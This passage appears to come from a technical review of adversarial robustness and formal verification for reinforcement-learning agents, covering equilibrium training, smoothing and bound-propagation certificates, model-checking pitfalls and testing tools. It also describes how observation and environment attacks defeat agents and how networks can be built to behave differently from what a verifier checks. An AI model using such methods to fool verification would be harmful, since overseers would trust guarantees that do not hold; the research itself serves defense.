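They prove that the trained pair satisfies these inequalities up to an error that shrinks as more episodes are used to estimate V. The proof assumes a limited learning rate and a smooth estimate of V. The guarantee concerns the limit of training, so it doesn't specify how many rounds a network needs to get within a given distance of equilibrium.

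One of the paper's own examples casts doubt on the theorem. The first player picks a number x and the second picks y, both between −50 and 50. The first player wants to make

f(x, y) = x³ − 9x² − 2x³y²

as small as possible, and the second wants to make it as large as possible. Guo and colleagues report that PATROL converges to the equilibrium, which they list as x = 6 and y = 0. At that point f is −108. But if y stays at 0, the first player can choose x = −50 and reduce f to −147,500. The point is only a local equilibrium, where small changes don't help. The function is smooth, so it is hard to reconcile this result with a theorem that covers every alternative policy.

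The paper's explanation of why training converges is also incomplete. It shows that each update reduces the gap between what the strongest current opponents can achieve on each side. However, it measures the reduction against the old opponents, and the next round has new ones. Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors play rock, and each then switches to the best reply, paper. Measured against the old opponents, the gap falls from 0 to −2. In the next round both opponents play paper, so the gap is 0 again, and the players can cycle forever. The theorem's limit on the learning rate excludes such large jumps, but the need for this limit shows that the argument about the gap can't prove convergence by itself.

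Guo and colleagues measured the robustness of the trained networks but did not prove it. They trained two kinds of attackers against agents in six games, including four simulated robot contests and StarCraft II. The attackers generally won less often against PATROL's agents than against agents trained by self-play, although the two differed little in Sumo with four-legged robots.

In every game, the attackers also won less often than the opponent that PATROL had trained alongside the victim. The attackers therefore weren't best responses, and their results are weak evidence that no opponent could do better than the trained one. The paper nevertheless presents these results as confirmation of the guarantee.

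Even a perfect equilibrium may guarantee a player only a low win rate. In You Shall Not Pass, one of PATROL's two players won 24 percent of games against the other. If the pair were at equilibrium, that would be the highest win rate that player could be sure of. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't promise any particular win rate, and that their guarantee doesn't extend to games like Go and poker, where players take turns.

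### Training against a faster attacker

In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) prove a more precise result for a different method. Their attacker may have only partial control of the other agent, which at each step follows the attacker's policy with probability p and its usual policy otherwise.

They first show that such an attack can't reduce the victim's return by more than 2p/(1 − γ)², if rewards are between 0 and 1. This bound, like the one for false observations, is usually weak. With γ = 0.99, it is informative only if the attacker controls fewer than 1 in 200 steps.

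Their defense is a training method in which the attacker learns much faster than the victim. In the basic version, the attacker computes an exact best response in every round, and the victim then takes one small step to improve against it. Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, had used a similar idea for games with hidden information and proved that exploitability approaches 0 in the limit. Liu and colleagues also bound the number of rounds. For the victim's policies π¹ to πᵀ in T rounds of training, they prove that

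(1/T) Σₜ Expl(πᵗ) ≤ min Expl(π) + δ

where Expl is the victim's worst-case return with the sign reversed. T grows in proportion to 1/δ², so halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

The guarantee applies to the average over all rounds, so the method outputs the policy from a randomly chosen round. Since no policy can be better than the minimum, at most half of the rounds can have an error above 2δ. But the theorem doesn't rule out that the final round is one of them. Liu and colleagues write that extra regularization could extend the result to the final policy.

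The theorem applies only to policies that are tables with a separate probability for each action in each state, which excludes neural networks. The number of rounds it gives depends on how often the players visit each state compared with how often an episode starts there. If every episode starts in the same state and then moves on, this ratio is infinite, and the theorem gives no finite number of rounds.

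Computing a best response in every round takes a lot of computation, so in a second version both sides take small steps, though the attacker's are much larger. In the theorem, the victim's step size is proportional to δ⁸ and the attacker's to δ⁴. For δ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the attacker's steps are 10,000 times as large. This version also converges in a polynomial number of rounds, but the number grows faster than in the first version as δ shrinks.

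Liu and colleagues tested both versions on Kuhn poker, a three-card game small enough that they could compute the exact worst case by searching the whole game. The version with exact best responses produced the least exploitable victims. The version that needs less computation came close when the attacker learned fast enough, but did worse when both sides learned at the same speed.

They then used the version that needs less computation to train neural networks for a simulated robot sumo contest. To test the resulting victims, they trained new attackers with PPO. The attackers did worse against these victims than against victims trained by self-play, fictitious play or equal-speed training. The theorem doesn't apply to these networks, and the contest is too complex to compute an exact best response, so the victims' worst-case performance is unknown.

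## Certificates from randomized smoothing and bound propagation

Bound propagation and randomized smoothing can produce certificates for a neural network policy. A certificate is a proved bound on the result of every attack within a stated threat model. Unlike model checkers and game solvers, these methods do not need an environment with few enough states to list. Bound propagation analyzes the network's calculations, and its certificates usually cover a single decision. Randomized smoothing adds noise to the observations and measures the agent's performance over thousands of episodes. Its certificates can cover a whole episode.

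### Pushing intervals through the network

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) introduces CARRL, a defense that runs on top of a trained agent. CARRL uses the worst-case action rule, but finding each action's lowest Q-value over the possible true states is too slow for real-time decisions, so it computes a lower bound on that value instead.

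Suppose the robot vacuum's battery reads 21 percent and ε is 2 points, so the true charge c is between 19 and 23. A tiny network with one hidden unit h values the two routes:

h = max(0, 23 − c), Q(kitchen) = 8 − h, Q(stairs) = 5

An undefended robot takes the reading as correct, values the kitchen at 6 and goes that way. CARRL uses the whole range of possible charges. Since h lies between 0 and 4, the kitchen is worth between 4 and 8. The stairs are worth 5 at any charge, which is more than the kitchen's worst case of 4, so a robot using CARRL takes the stairs. This cautious choice risks a fall because the network assigns a lower value to running out of charge.

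These bounds are exact because 23 − c is never negative in this range. When the input z to a hidden unit could have either sign, CARRL replaces the bend in max(0, z) with two parallel lines. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

u/(u − l) · z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

Straight-line bounds on max(0, z) are easy to propagate through the next layer, but the lower line falls below 0, which max(0, z) never does. The bounds therefore get looser as ε grows. In one example with a large ε, Everett and colleagues found a lowest Q-value of 0.3 by sampling, while the proved lower bound was 0.16.

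CARRL is fast, taking 0.68 milliseconds per decision on CartPole, compared with 0.24 for the network alone. A gradient attack with ε = 0.075 cut the undefended agent's return from 200 to 105, and CARRL restored it to 200 when it allowed for an ε of 0.1. However, the attack was designed to fool an agent that treats its observations as accurate, so it wasn't adaptive, and 200 is only a weak upper bound on the worst-case return. Allowing for too large an ε also does harm. In a simulation where the agent had to avoid another moving agent, setting ε to 2 made the agent run away and never reach its goal.

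### Why a guarantee for each step is not enough

CARRL's certificate gives a limit on how much worse the chosen action can be than the best one for the true state. The limit is the highest upper bound of any action minus the lower bound of the chosen action. In the vacuum example, the limit is 8 − 5 = 3, so the stairs are at most 3 points worse than the best route.

This limit covers only one decision, because a Q-value is calculated as if the agent acts well from the next step on. An attacker who can alter the reading every evening might reduce the robot's score by 3 points each time, or 90 points over thirty evenings. That total holds only if the Q-values are correct, as Everett and colleagues assume. If each Q-value can be off by α, the limit for one decision rises by 2α, and this error also accumulates.

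A similar problem arises with ordinary sensor noise. Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to twice the sensor's standard deviation, which covers about 95 percent of readings. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 readings in an episode stay within this range is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

A proof that no allowed perturbation changes any action would avoid these problems, but no such proof is possible if even one action can be changed. Kumar, Levine and Feizi point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that some decisions matter much more than others. In Pong, for example, the agent's moves matter most when the ball is approaching its paddle. Kumar and colleagues therefore certify the total reward directly and allow some actions to change.

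### Randomized smoothing for classifiers

Their method builds on randomized smoothing, a defense for image classifiers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the standard definition of a smoothed classifier, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input number and returns the class the original classifier is most likely to choose. If one class is sufficiently more likely than the others, no perturbation up to a certain length can change the smoothed classifier's answer.

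The length here is the l2 norm, or ordinary Euclidean distance. Suppose the original classifier picks a class with probability p when it receives the image with noise. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance of at most ε, the probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The noisy versions of the original image and of the altered one form two bell curves whose centers are at most ε apart. Where the curves overlap, the same noisy image could have come from either one, and the classifier gives it the same answer in both cases. This limits how much its answers can differ between the two curves. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, identifies the classifier whose answers differ the most. This classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary perpendicular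 to the perturbation, and the formula gives the probability for this worst case.

### Attackers who react to earlier steps

In policy smoothing, the agent adds fresh noise to each observation before passing it to the policy. The classifier proof does not apply here, even if all the observations in an episode are joined into one long vector, because it assumes that the attacker picks the whole perturbation before any noise is drawn. A real attacker can watch the agent and react.

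Suppose the attacker wins if the agent makes a mistake at either of two steps. The attacker perturbs the first observation and watches what the agent does. If the agent makes a mistake, the attacker has won and leaves the second observation alone. Otherwise, it uses the rest of its perturbation budget on the second observation. The second perturbation therefore depends on the first step's noise, which affected the agent's action. Together, the attacked observations no longer follow a Gaussian distribution with a shifted mean, so the smoothing proof for classifiers fails.

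Kumar and colleagues solved this problem by proving an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They first show that randomness doesn't help the attacker, because for every random strategy there is a fixed rule that does at least as much damage. They then consider the last two perturbations together. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so in the worst case only the combined length of the two perturbations matters, and the attacker does at least as well by putting all of it into the earlier one. Repeating this argument back to the start of the episode shows that a worst-case attacker can put the entire perturbation into the first number of the first observation. The attacker then has no earlier noise to react to, so the classifier formula applies again.

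In the resulting theorem, p is the probability that the noisy agent achieves some outcome without an attack, such as a return of at least 100. Under any attack, the probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ), where ε is now the total l2 length of all the perturbations in the episode. Real attackers can usually do more damage by perturbing later observations than the first one, but the bound holds however they divide the perturbation across the episode.

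The theorem holds for any policy and environment, including those with memory, so it is well suited to reactive defenses. For example, a denoiser could process each observation after the agent adds the noise, and the certificate would cover the denoiser and policy together, even if the denoiser remembers earlier observations. Kumar and colleagues didn't test this combination.

The threat model assumes that the attacker acts before the agent draws the noise. It excludes attackers who can predict the noise or change the numbers inside the agent's software after the noise has been added.

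### What the bound is worth in a long episode

Suppose the noisy agent succeeds in 90 percent of episodes without an attack. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If the attacker's total budget equals σ, the agent still succeeds with probability at least Φ(1.28 − 1), or about 0.61.

Squared perturbation lengths add up over an episode, so the total length of equal perturbations grows with the square root of the number of steps. A perturbation of 0.1σ at every step reaches a total of σ in 100 steps and 2σ in 400, where the bound is only about 0.24. A whole-episode budget also covers attackers who perturb only one critical step. With a budget of σ, that perturbation could be ten times as large as an even share over 100 steps.

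Adding more noise can improve the bound, but it makes the task harder. Suppose doubling σ lowers the agent's success rate without an attack from 90 to 70 percent. The bound then falls from 0.61 to 0.51 for an attack budget equal to the original σ, but rises from 0.24 to 0.32 for twice that budget. The best noise level therefore depends on the size of the attack the designer expects.

The true value of p is unknown, so the evaluator must estimate it from sample episodes. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes and 95 percent confidence. At this level, one standard correction subtracts about 0.014 from a success rate measured over 10,000 episodes, lowering the bound from 0.61 to 0.58. With only 100 episodes, it subtracts 0.136, and the bound falls to 0.39. A certificate with 95 percent confidence has up to a 5 percent chance of being too high because of a lucky sample, but if it is correct,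 it holds for every attack within the budget.

### Certifying the return

Most tasks have more than two possible outcomes, so to certify an expected return, Kumar and colleagues bound the probability of reaching each possible score and combine the results. In CartPole, the agent earns 1 point for each step it keeps the pole up, so the expected return is the sum of its probabilities of surviving to each step. They estimated each of the 200 probabilities at 99.975 percent confidence so that the bound on the sum would hold with 95 percent confidence.

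*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies agents against an attacker who can perturb every observation by up to ε in ℓ2 norm. Over H steps, the combined perturbation can have an ℓ2 norm of up to ε√H. The paper gives three bounds on the return.

CROP's expectation bound is simple but very loose. It subtracts an amount proportional to ε√H/σ from the agent's average return, and this amount also depends on the largest and smallest returns the task allows. CROP's percentile bound uses the same formula as policy smoothing, with ε√H as the budget. With ε = 0.1σ and 100 steps, if the noisy agent scores at least 18 in 85 percent of unattacked episodes, its median score under attack is also at least 18. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, object that CROP covers only attackers who don't adapt. The adaptive lemma removes this limitation for the percentile bound, since an attacker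 who stays within ε at every step also stays within ε√H overall.

Wu and colleagues' third bound applies smoothing at each step instead of to the whole episode at once. The agent averages its Q-values over many noisy copies of each observation and takes the action with the highest average. This takes more computation per decision than policy smoothing, which uses a single noisy copy. The gap between the two highest averages determines a certified radius within which the action can't change. If Q-values range from 0 to 1 and the top two averages are 0.8 and 0.6, the radius is about 0.29σ.

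When ε exceeds the radius, the method lists the other actions the attacker might trigger and follows each one, building a tree of possible episodes. The lowest return in the tree is the certified bound. The search resembles calculating exact worst cases in finite models, but it works only in deterministic environments, and the tree can grow quickly. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, it could have over a million branches.

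ReCePS treats an attack as a change in the probabilities of the possible episodes, limited by the attack budget ε and the noise level σ. It uses convex optimization to find the lowest average return within that limit. Total variation distance is one way to measure this change. For Gaussian noise and a total l2 budget of ε, it is at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. When ε = σ, this bound is about 0.38, so an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time keeps a success rate of at least about 52 percent under attack.

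The table applies three of these formulas to the same hypothetical agent, which succeeds in 90 percent of noisy episodes without an attack. The attacker can perturb each observation by up to 0.1σ. The figures do not include the correction for sampling.

| Steps | Total budget | CROP's expectation bound | Total variation bound | Policy smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5σ | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
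| 100 | σ | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 400 | 2σ | below 0 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

ReCePS can use other measures of change that give tighter bounds. Mu and colleagues report better certificates than policy smoothing and attribute them partly to not having to divide the return into thresholds. But Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which the policy smoothing bound is exact. If the return in such a game falls steadily as the first number in the observation rises, a single attack lowers the chance of reaching each threshold by the full amount the bound allows. No valid method that uses only the agent's unattacked returns can give a stronger guarantee, so any improvement must come from making better use of a limited number of episodes or thresholds.

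Mu and colleagues also simplify their analysis by placing the whole perturbation in the first step. The adaptive lemma justifies this for Gaussian noise and l2 budgets, but it doesn't cover attacks that replace the agent's actions, which ReCePS also certifies.

### Certificates for risk-averse users

An average can hide disastrous episodes. Li and colleagues later extended ReCePS to a measure that penalizes variation in the return X:

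(1/β) · log E[exp(βX)], with β below 0

Suppose one agent always earns 50, and another earns 0 or 100 with equal probability. With β = −0.02, the first is still worth 50, but the second is worth only about 28. This measure never exceeds the expected return, so a lower bound on the measure is also a lower bound on the expected return.

They also found that training an agent to be risk-averse usually raised its certified bounds, even when they certified its ordinary average return. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft task, the bounds improved as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, but fell at −0.8, where the agent had become too cautious. CartPole showed a similar pattern.

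To explain this, Li and colleagues studied an agent that decides when to repair a machine. A repair costs 2 before the machine fails and 5 afterwards. The risk-averse agent repairs earlier, which they say makes its decision less likely to change under a false reading. This explanation seems incomplete, because a false reading can change the decision whenever the true wear is within ε of the agent's threshold, and this range is equally wide for an early threshold and a late one. The benefit may instead come from mistakes having milder consequences, since a machine that misses an early repair is still far from failure.

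### Certified and attacked returns side by side

Kumar and colleagues attacked a smoothed agent and an undefended agent on CartPole, and compared their returns with the smoothed agent's certified minimum. At large attack budgets, the undefended agent's return fell below that minimum, so the smoothed agent was provably better in the worst case. The same was true in a version of Pong that ends after one point.

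The smoothed agent's return under attack stayed well above the return its certificate guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak. Their attack looked for perturbations that did harm on average over 128 samples of noise, but the agent acts on a single sample, so a perturbation that works on average may fail on that sample.

The certificate was useless in a full game of Pong, where a player needs 21 points to win, because the theorem must also hold in environments where one early perturbation ruins everything that follows. In Pong, a lost point has little effect on the next one. An attacker needs about five times the total budget to do the same damage in each of 25 rounds as in one, but the agent can't tolerate five times as much noise.

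Wu and colleagues compared their bounds with returns under PGD attacks on Pong and Freeway. The attacked returns never fell below the certificates. The tree search bound equaled the attacked return over a wide range of budgets, so the worst case at those budgets is known exactly. Some of these budgets may have been too small to change any action. On Freeway, the bounds for agents trained with SA regularization were also fairly tight at large budgets. On Pong, the tree search gave a useful bound only for small budgets and little noise.

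Some agents had the same return under PGD but very different certificates, so testing with PGD alone would have made them look equally robust.

### When a small distance is the wrong limit

A certificate holds against every attack whose perturbations stay within its budget. To apply it to a real attack, an evaluator has to convert the attack's size into the same units. Many attacks on Atari agents limit the change to each pixel, while most smoothing certificates limit the l2 length of the whole change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by one gray level gives a perturbation of l2 length 84/255, or about 0.33. Wu and colleagues found that a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited most agents on Pong. If they used the same pixel scale, this change is at least 11 times σ in a single frame, and the smoothing formula gives almost no guarantee against it.

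Distance is also a poor measure of how much an observation's meaning has changed. Suppose a ball in a video game covers four pixels, each 0.5 brighter than the background. Erasing it is a perturbation of l2 length 1. Changing every pixel by three gray levels has almost the same length, but a person would barely notice it. An l2 certificate with a budget of 1 covers both changes, and one with a budget of 0.5 covers neither, even though only the first change hides something the agent needs to know.

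A limit on the change to each pixel would separate these two examples, but it would leave out attacks that erase the ball. Even a valid certificate for this limit gives no guarantee against such attacks, or against SHIFT's false images, which change what the scene appears to show.

Raising the budget until it covers such attacks usually doesn't help, because there may be no policy that does well against them, as with the pedestrian missing from the crosswalk. Any valid certificate would then have to be low.

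Defining the allowed changes by their meaning can work better. In a Pong experiment, Everett and colleagues let the attacker move the ball down by up to 7 pixels. CARRL listed the possible true positions, computed the Q-values for each, and chose the action with the highest worst-case Q-value. This recovered much of the lost score and worked best when the number of pixels it allowed for was close to the attacker's actual limit. However, the designer has to know what the attacker will change, because the list would not cover an attacker who moved the ball up or hid it.

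Everett and colleagues also tested CARRL against another agent that tried to collide with the defended one. Every observation was accurate, but CARRL treated the opponent's position as uncertain, so the defended agent kept a greater distance. This reduced collisions, but without a guarantee, because the certificate covers only false observations.

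## What a proof about a model leaves open about the deployed agent

A correct proof doesn't guarantee that the deployed agent is safe. The model may have the wrong probabilities, the model checker may stop too early, the network may round its numbers differently on another machine, or the proved property may leave out something the user cares about.

### Errors in the environment model

A model checker needs every state and transition written out, so published checks often use simplified tasks. In 2022, Gross and colleagues checked an agent for the Atari game Freeway using a version with fewer pixels in which the chicken stays in the middle column. This is a reasonable way to try out a method, but a network trained on the small images can't take the original game's screen as input, so the results don't apply to any agent that plays the full game.

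A model can include every state and still have the wrong probabilities. Suppose a model of the robot vacuum has two states, working and fallen, and sets the chance of a fall each evening to 0. A model checker correctly verifies that the robot in the model never falls. If the true chance is 0.001, the real robot will eventually fall with probability 1, and its chance of falling within 1,000 evenings is 63 percent. A log of 1,000 evenings could easily contain no falls, so the designer might not notice the error.

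A small error in the model does less harm over a short period. If the model's probabilities for the next state are within 0.001 of the true ones in total variation distance, the probability of any event within T steps is off by at most 0.001 × T. That is 0.03 over 30 steps, but at 1,000 steps the bound reaches 1 and no longer constrains the probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes a case from circuit design in which researchers used model checking to study slight changes in component reliability and found a flaw in an earlier analysis.

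An attacker can also cause the error. *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis, 2021) studies attackers who alter the transition probabilities, for example by putting another robot in a warehouse robot's way. The agent's policy and observations stay the same. The attacker can change probabilities only at certain states or transitions, and each by a limited amount. This limit applies to the environment, so it isn't comparable with ε.

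A major question is whether the attacker can create transitions that were impossible before, for example by removing a shelf that blocked the way to a stairwell. In one test, an agent on a 3 × 3 grid had to reach a goal within 6 steps while avoiding hazards. The attacker controlled one cell and could change each probability by up to 0.1. The table shows how much the agent's chance of success fell.

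| Cell under attack | Existing transitions only | New transitions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.007 | 0.17 |
| Center | 0.056 | 0.24 |
| Next to a hazard | 0.094 | 0.15 |

An analysis limited to existing transitions would have rated an attack on the start as almost harmless. On a 5 × 5 grid, with changes of up to 0.3, an attacker who controlled five cells and could add transitions reduced the agent's chance of success from above 95 percent to nearly 0. An attacker who controlled three cells and couldn't add transitions reduced it only to 85 percent.

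Oakley and colleagues found these attacks with a numerical optimizer that adjusts the probabilities step by step. The optimizer can get stuck at an attack that no small adjustment improves, so the worst attack may do more damage than the ones it found. To prove a limit on the damage, an evaluator can instead check a Markov chain in which each probability is a range. Oakley and colleagues show that this works for the attackers they tested.

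They also prove that changing the result of an action has no effect if the fixed policy never takes that action. This no longer holds if the attacker can also falsify observations. Suppose the vacuum's battery is at 23 percent every evening, and an attacker waxes the stairs, raising the chance of a fall there from 5 to 50 percent. With true readings, the robot still goes through the kitchen and never falls. False readings that send it to the stairs would alone give it a 5 percent chance of falling each evening, but both attacks together make it 50 percent, a risk that checking each attack separately would miss.

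### When the solver stops too early

Suppose the vacuum has stalled at the top of the stairs. Each second, it falls with probability 0.0000004, drives away safely with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. Falling and driving away are equally likely, so the probability that it eventually falls is 0.5.

Value iteration starts with an estimate of x = 0 and repeatedly computes

x_new = 0.0000004 + 0.9999992 · x

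The first sweep raises the estimate to 0.0000004. A common rule is to stop when the estimate changes by less than a millionth, so the tool stops here and reports that a fall is almost impossible. A rule based on the relative change would run longer but still stop at about 0.22. Both rules make the robot look safer than it is, because the estimate approaches the true probability from below.

Value iteration has a sound stopping rule for discounted returns, since each sweep shrinks the error by a known factor, γ. The probability that the agent ever falls has no discount, so that rule doesn't apply. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule for such probabilities until about a decade ago. Variants of value iteration are still the default in PRISM and Storm.

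Interval iteration solves the problem by computing a second estimate that starts at 1 and moves down. In the example, the first sweep gives a range from 0.0000004 to 0.9999996, which is too wide for the tool to stop. Narrowing the range to a millionth takes about 17 million sweeps. Before it starts, the tool must also merge the states of any loop in which the agent could stay forever. Otherwise two rooms that lead only to each other could both keep an upper estimate of 1, because each room's estimate is computed from the other's.

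*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) proposed an alternative to interval iteration that performed comparably. But *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration omits a detail that matters on 1 of 78 benchmark models. It also reports that one model checker's implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards fails to converge on some inputs.

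They therefore proved their own implementation correct with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. Their code rounds lower estimates down and upper estimates up, so rounding can widen the range but can't exclude the true probability. The verified code ran about as fast as unverified code on 49 benchmark problems with between 1 million and 100 million states. The proof doesn't cover the software that reads the model and merges the loops.

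Another solution is to leave the solver unverified and check its answer. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, have the solver output a number for each state, along with any extra information needed to prove that the numbers are valid bounds. For an upper bound in a Markov chain, the number for each state must be at least the average of the numbers for the next states, weighted by their probabilities. A fall counts as 1 and a safe exit as 0. For the stalled vacuum, an upper bound of 0.5 passes:

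0.0000004 · 1 + 0.0000004 · 0 + 0.9999992 · 0.5 = 0.5

The false answer of 0.0000004 fails the check because the same calculation gives about 0.0000008. The check takes one line, even though interval iteration needs millions of sweeps to find the answer.

Lower bounds on the probability of a fall need more information. If a robot circles between two rooms forever and never falls, both rooms could still be given a bound of 1, because each bound would equal the average of the bounds for the next states. So for each state with a positive bound, the solver also has to output a number of steps, to show that a fall can happen from there.

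Chatterjee and colleagues solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Runs on models with more than 10 million states usually timed out, but the factory chain from the denoiser study has only 11,629 states, so anyone repeating that study could probably certify its probabilities this way. The certificates would cover only the finished chain and wouldn't reveal any errors in how COOL-MC built it from the network's outputs.

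### Rounding in the network

Rounding in the network's arithmetic can also invalidate a proof. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000 because the format can't store the exact sum, so subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. Doing the subtraction first and then adding 1 gives 1. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic gets 1 either way, but the deployed network's result depends on the order.

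Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that an attacker can exploit differences caused by floating point error. They found altered images that trained classifiers got wrong, although a verifier had declared the classifiers robust to changes of that size. They also built a network that made a second verifier, which computes approximate bounds, give a wrong answer.

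Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, demonstrated a more deliberate attack, using networks built to detect the order or precision of the computer's operations and behave differently as a result. A verifier can correctly bound what such a network would compute with exact numbers and still be wrong about the deployed version. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. But someone has to build this behavior into the network, so the attack mainly threatens users who get their networks from people they don't trust.

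Both studies concern verifiers that analyze a network's calculations, as bound propagation does. COOL-MC instead runs the network and records its actions, so its results include the rounding on the machine used. On different hardware, the agent might still choose another action when two Q-values are almost equal. For a small finite model, a simple fix is to save the checked action for every observation in a table and deploy the table instead of the network. If the proof covers false observations, the table must include those too.

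### A correct proof of the wrong property

A model checker proves only the formula it is given. In the taxi study, the exact worst-case probability under attack was 0 for driving forever without a passenger and 0.44 for driving forever with one. Someone who checked only the first property might have concluded that the taxi couldn't end up driving forever. Both formulas require the taxi to have finished exactly one job, so neither covers a taxi that drives forever before completing its first.

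A formula can also contain a simple mistake. One property in the study seems to describe a taxi that runs out of fuel before finishing a job and never visits the gas station at x = 1, y = 2. The printed formula requires that x ≠ 1 and y ≠ 2 are never both true, which confines the taxi to the station's row and column and allows it to visit the station. It should require that x = 1 and y = 2 are never both true. The mistake may be only in the printed version, but a model checker would accept either formula. To catch such errors, a user can test the formula on a few short runs where the right answer is obvious, such as one in which the taxi stops at the station.

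Rewards can be wrong in the same way. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spaceship agent that hits the ground at high speed because its reward puts too much weight on landing fast. Even a valid certificate of high return for this agent would not mean that the ship lands safely.

### Testing without a written-out model

Many environments exist only as simulators, with no list of states or probabilities. Gimitest can test agents in these environments using only the two functions that most simulators provide, one to start an episode and one to carry out an action. The tester can add code before or after each call to change the starting conditions, alter an observation or record what happened.

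Gross and colleagues tested a publicly available agent for Lunar Lander by varying the initial push on the spacecraft. Random tests showed that the agent was especially unsafe when pushed down and to the right. An evolutionary search and a fuzzing method, which keeps modifying inputs that have revealed weaknesses, instead found distinct clusters of failures. Any one of the three methods alone would have given an incomplete picture of the agent's failures.

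Another approach, metamorphic testing, is useful when nobody knows what the right result should be, because it compares two related cases instead. In Cart Pole, an agent that can balance the pole from a difficult starting position should also manage from an easier one, where the pole is closer to upright. Researchers found over 100 cases where the agent succeeded from the harder position and failed from the easier one. However, an agent that fails from both positions passes this test, so passing isn't evidence that the agent works.

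The tool can also test policies against opponents. In Connect Four, the second player's trained policy won after four of the seven possible opening moves and lost after the other three. Its average win rate over the seven openings would be 57 percent, but an opponent who knew the results could beat it every time.

Gross and colleagues describe Gimitest as a tool for testing policies rather than verifying them. Tests can still support a statistical guarantee if the attack is fixed. If 3,000 independent episodes include no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that this kind of analysis, known as statistical model checking, works particularly well when the model has no open choices and the property covers a limited time. If the attacker can choose a different attack, the model has an open choice, and the 0.1 percent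 bound doesn't apply to the worst case. The simulator can also differ from the real environment, just as a written-out model can.

### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending such proofs to AI systems in the physical world. Their framework has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that, in the model, the system meets the specification. In the much smaller vacuum example, these parts are an MDP, a PCTL property and a model checker.

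The main argument for formally verifying an agent under attack is that a proof covers every attack the model allows. The model doesn't have to be exact, because it can use ranges of probabilities and leave an opponent's choices unspecified, so that the real environment is one of many that the proof covers.

There is some evidence that formal models can be useful outside simulations. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe mobile robots in offices and care homes that repeat their model checking as their maps change. They also report that, in a real trial, underwater vehicles collecting data from sensors did better with policies derived from a model than with existing hand-designed ones. These results measure performance in ordinary use, so they are only weak evidence that a proved limit would hold against an attacker.

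Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world are out of reach, and that proofs will at best cover rough approximations of how those systems behave. An attacker makes this problem worse by searching for errors in the model and exploiting them every time, when they would otherwise matter only if the agent happened to encounter them. A more cautious model would cover more attacks, but if no policy can withstand one of those attacks, such as erasing a pedestrian from a car's only camera image, then no proof is possible.

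A proof does at least make its assumptions explicit, so the defender knows what to protect. If a proof about a robot vacuum assumes that the battery reading is never off by more than 3 points, the designer can add a second sensor and have the robot stop when the two readings are too far apart. It is much harder to monitor the assumption that the model includes everything an opponent could do.
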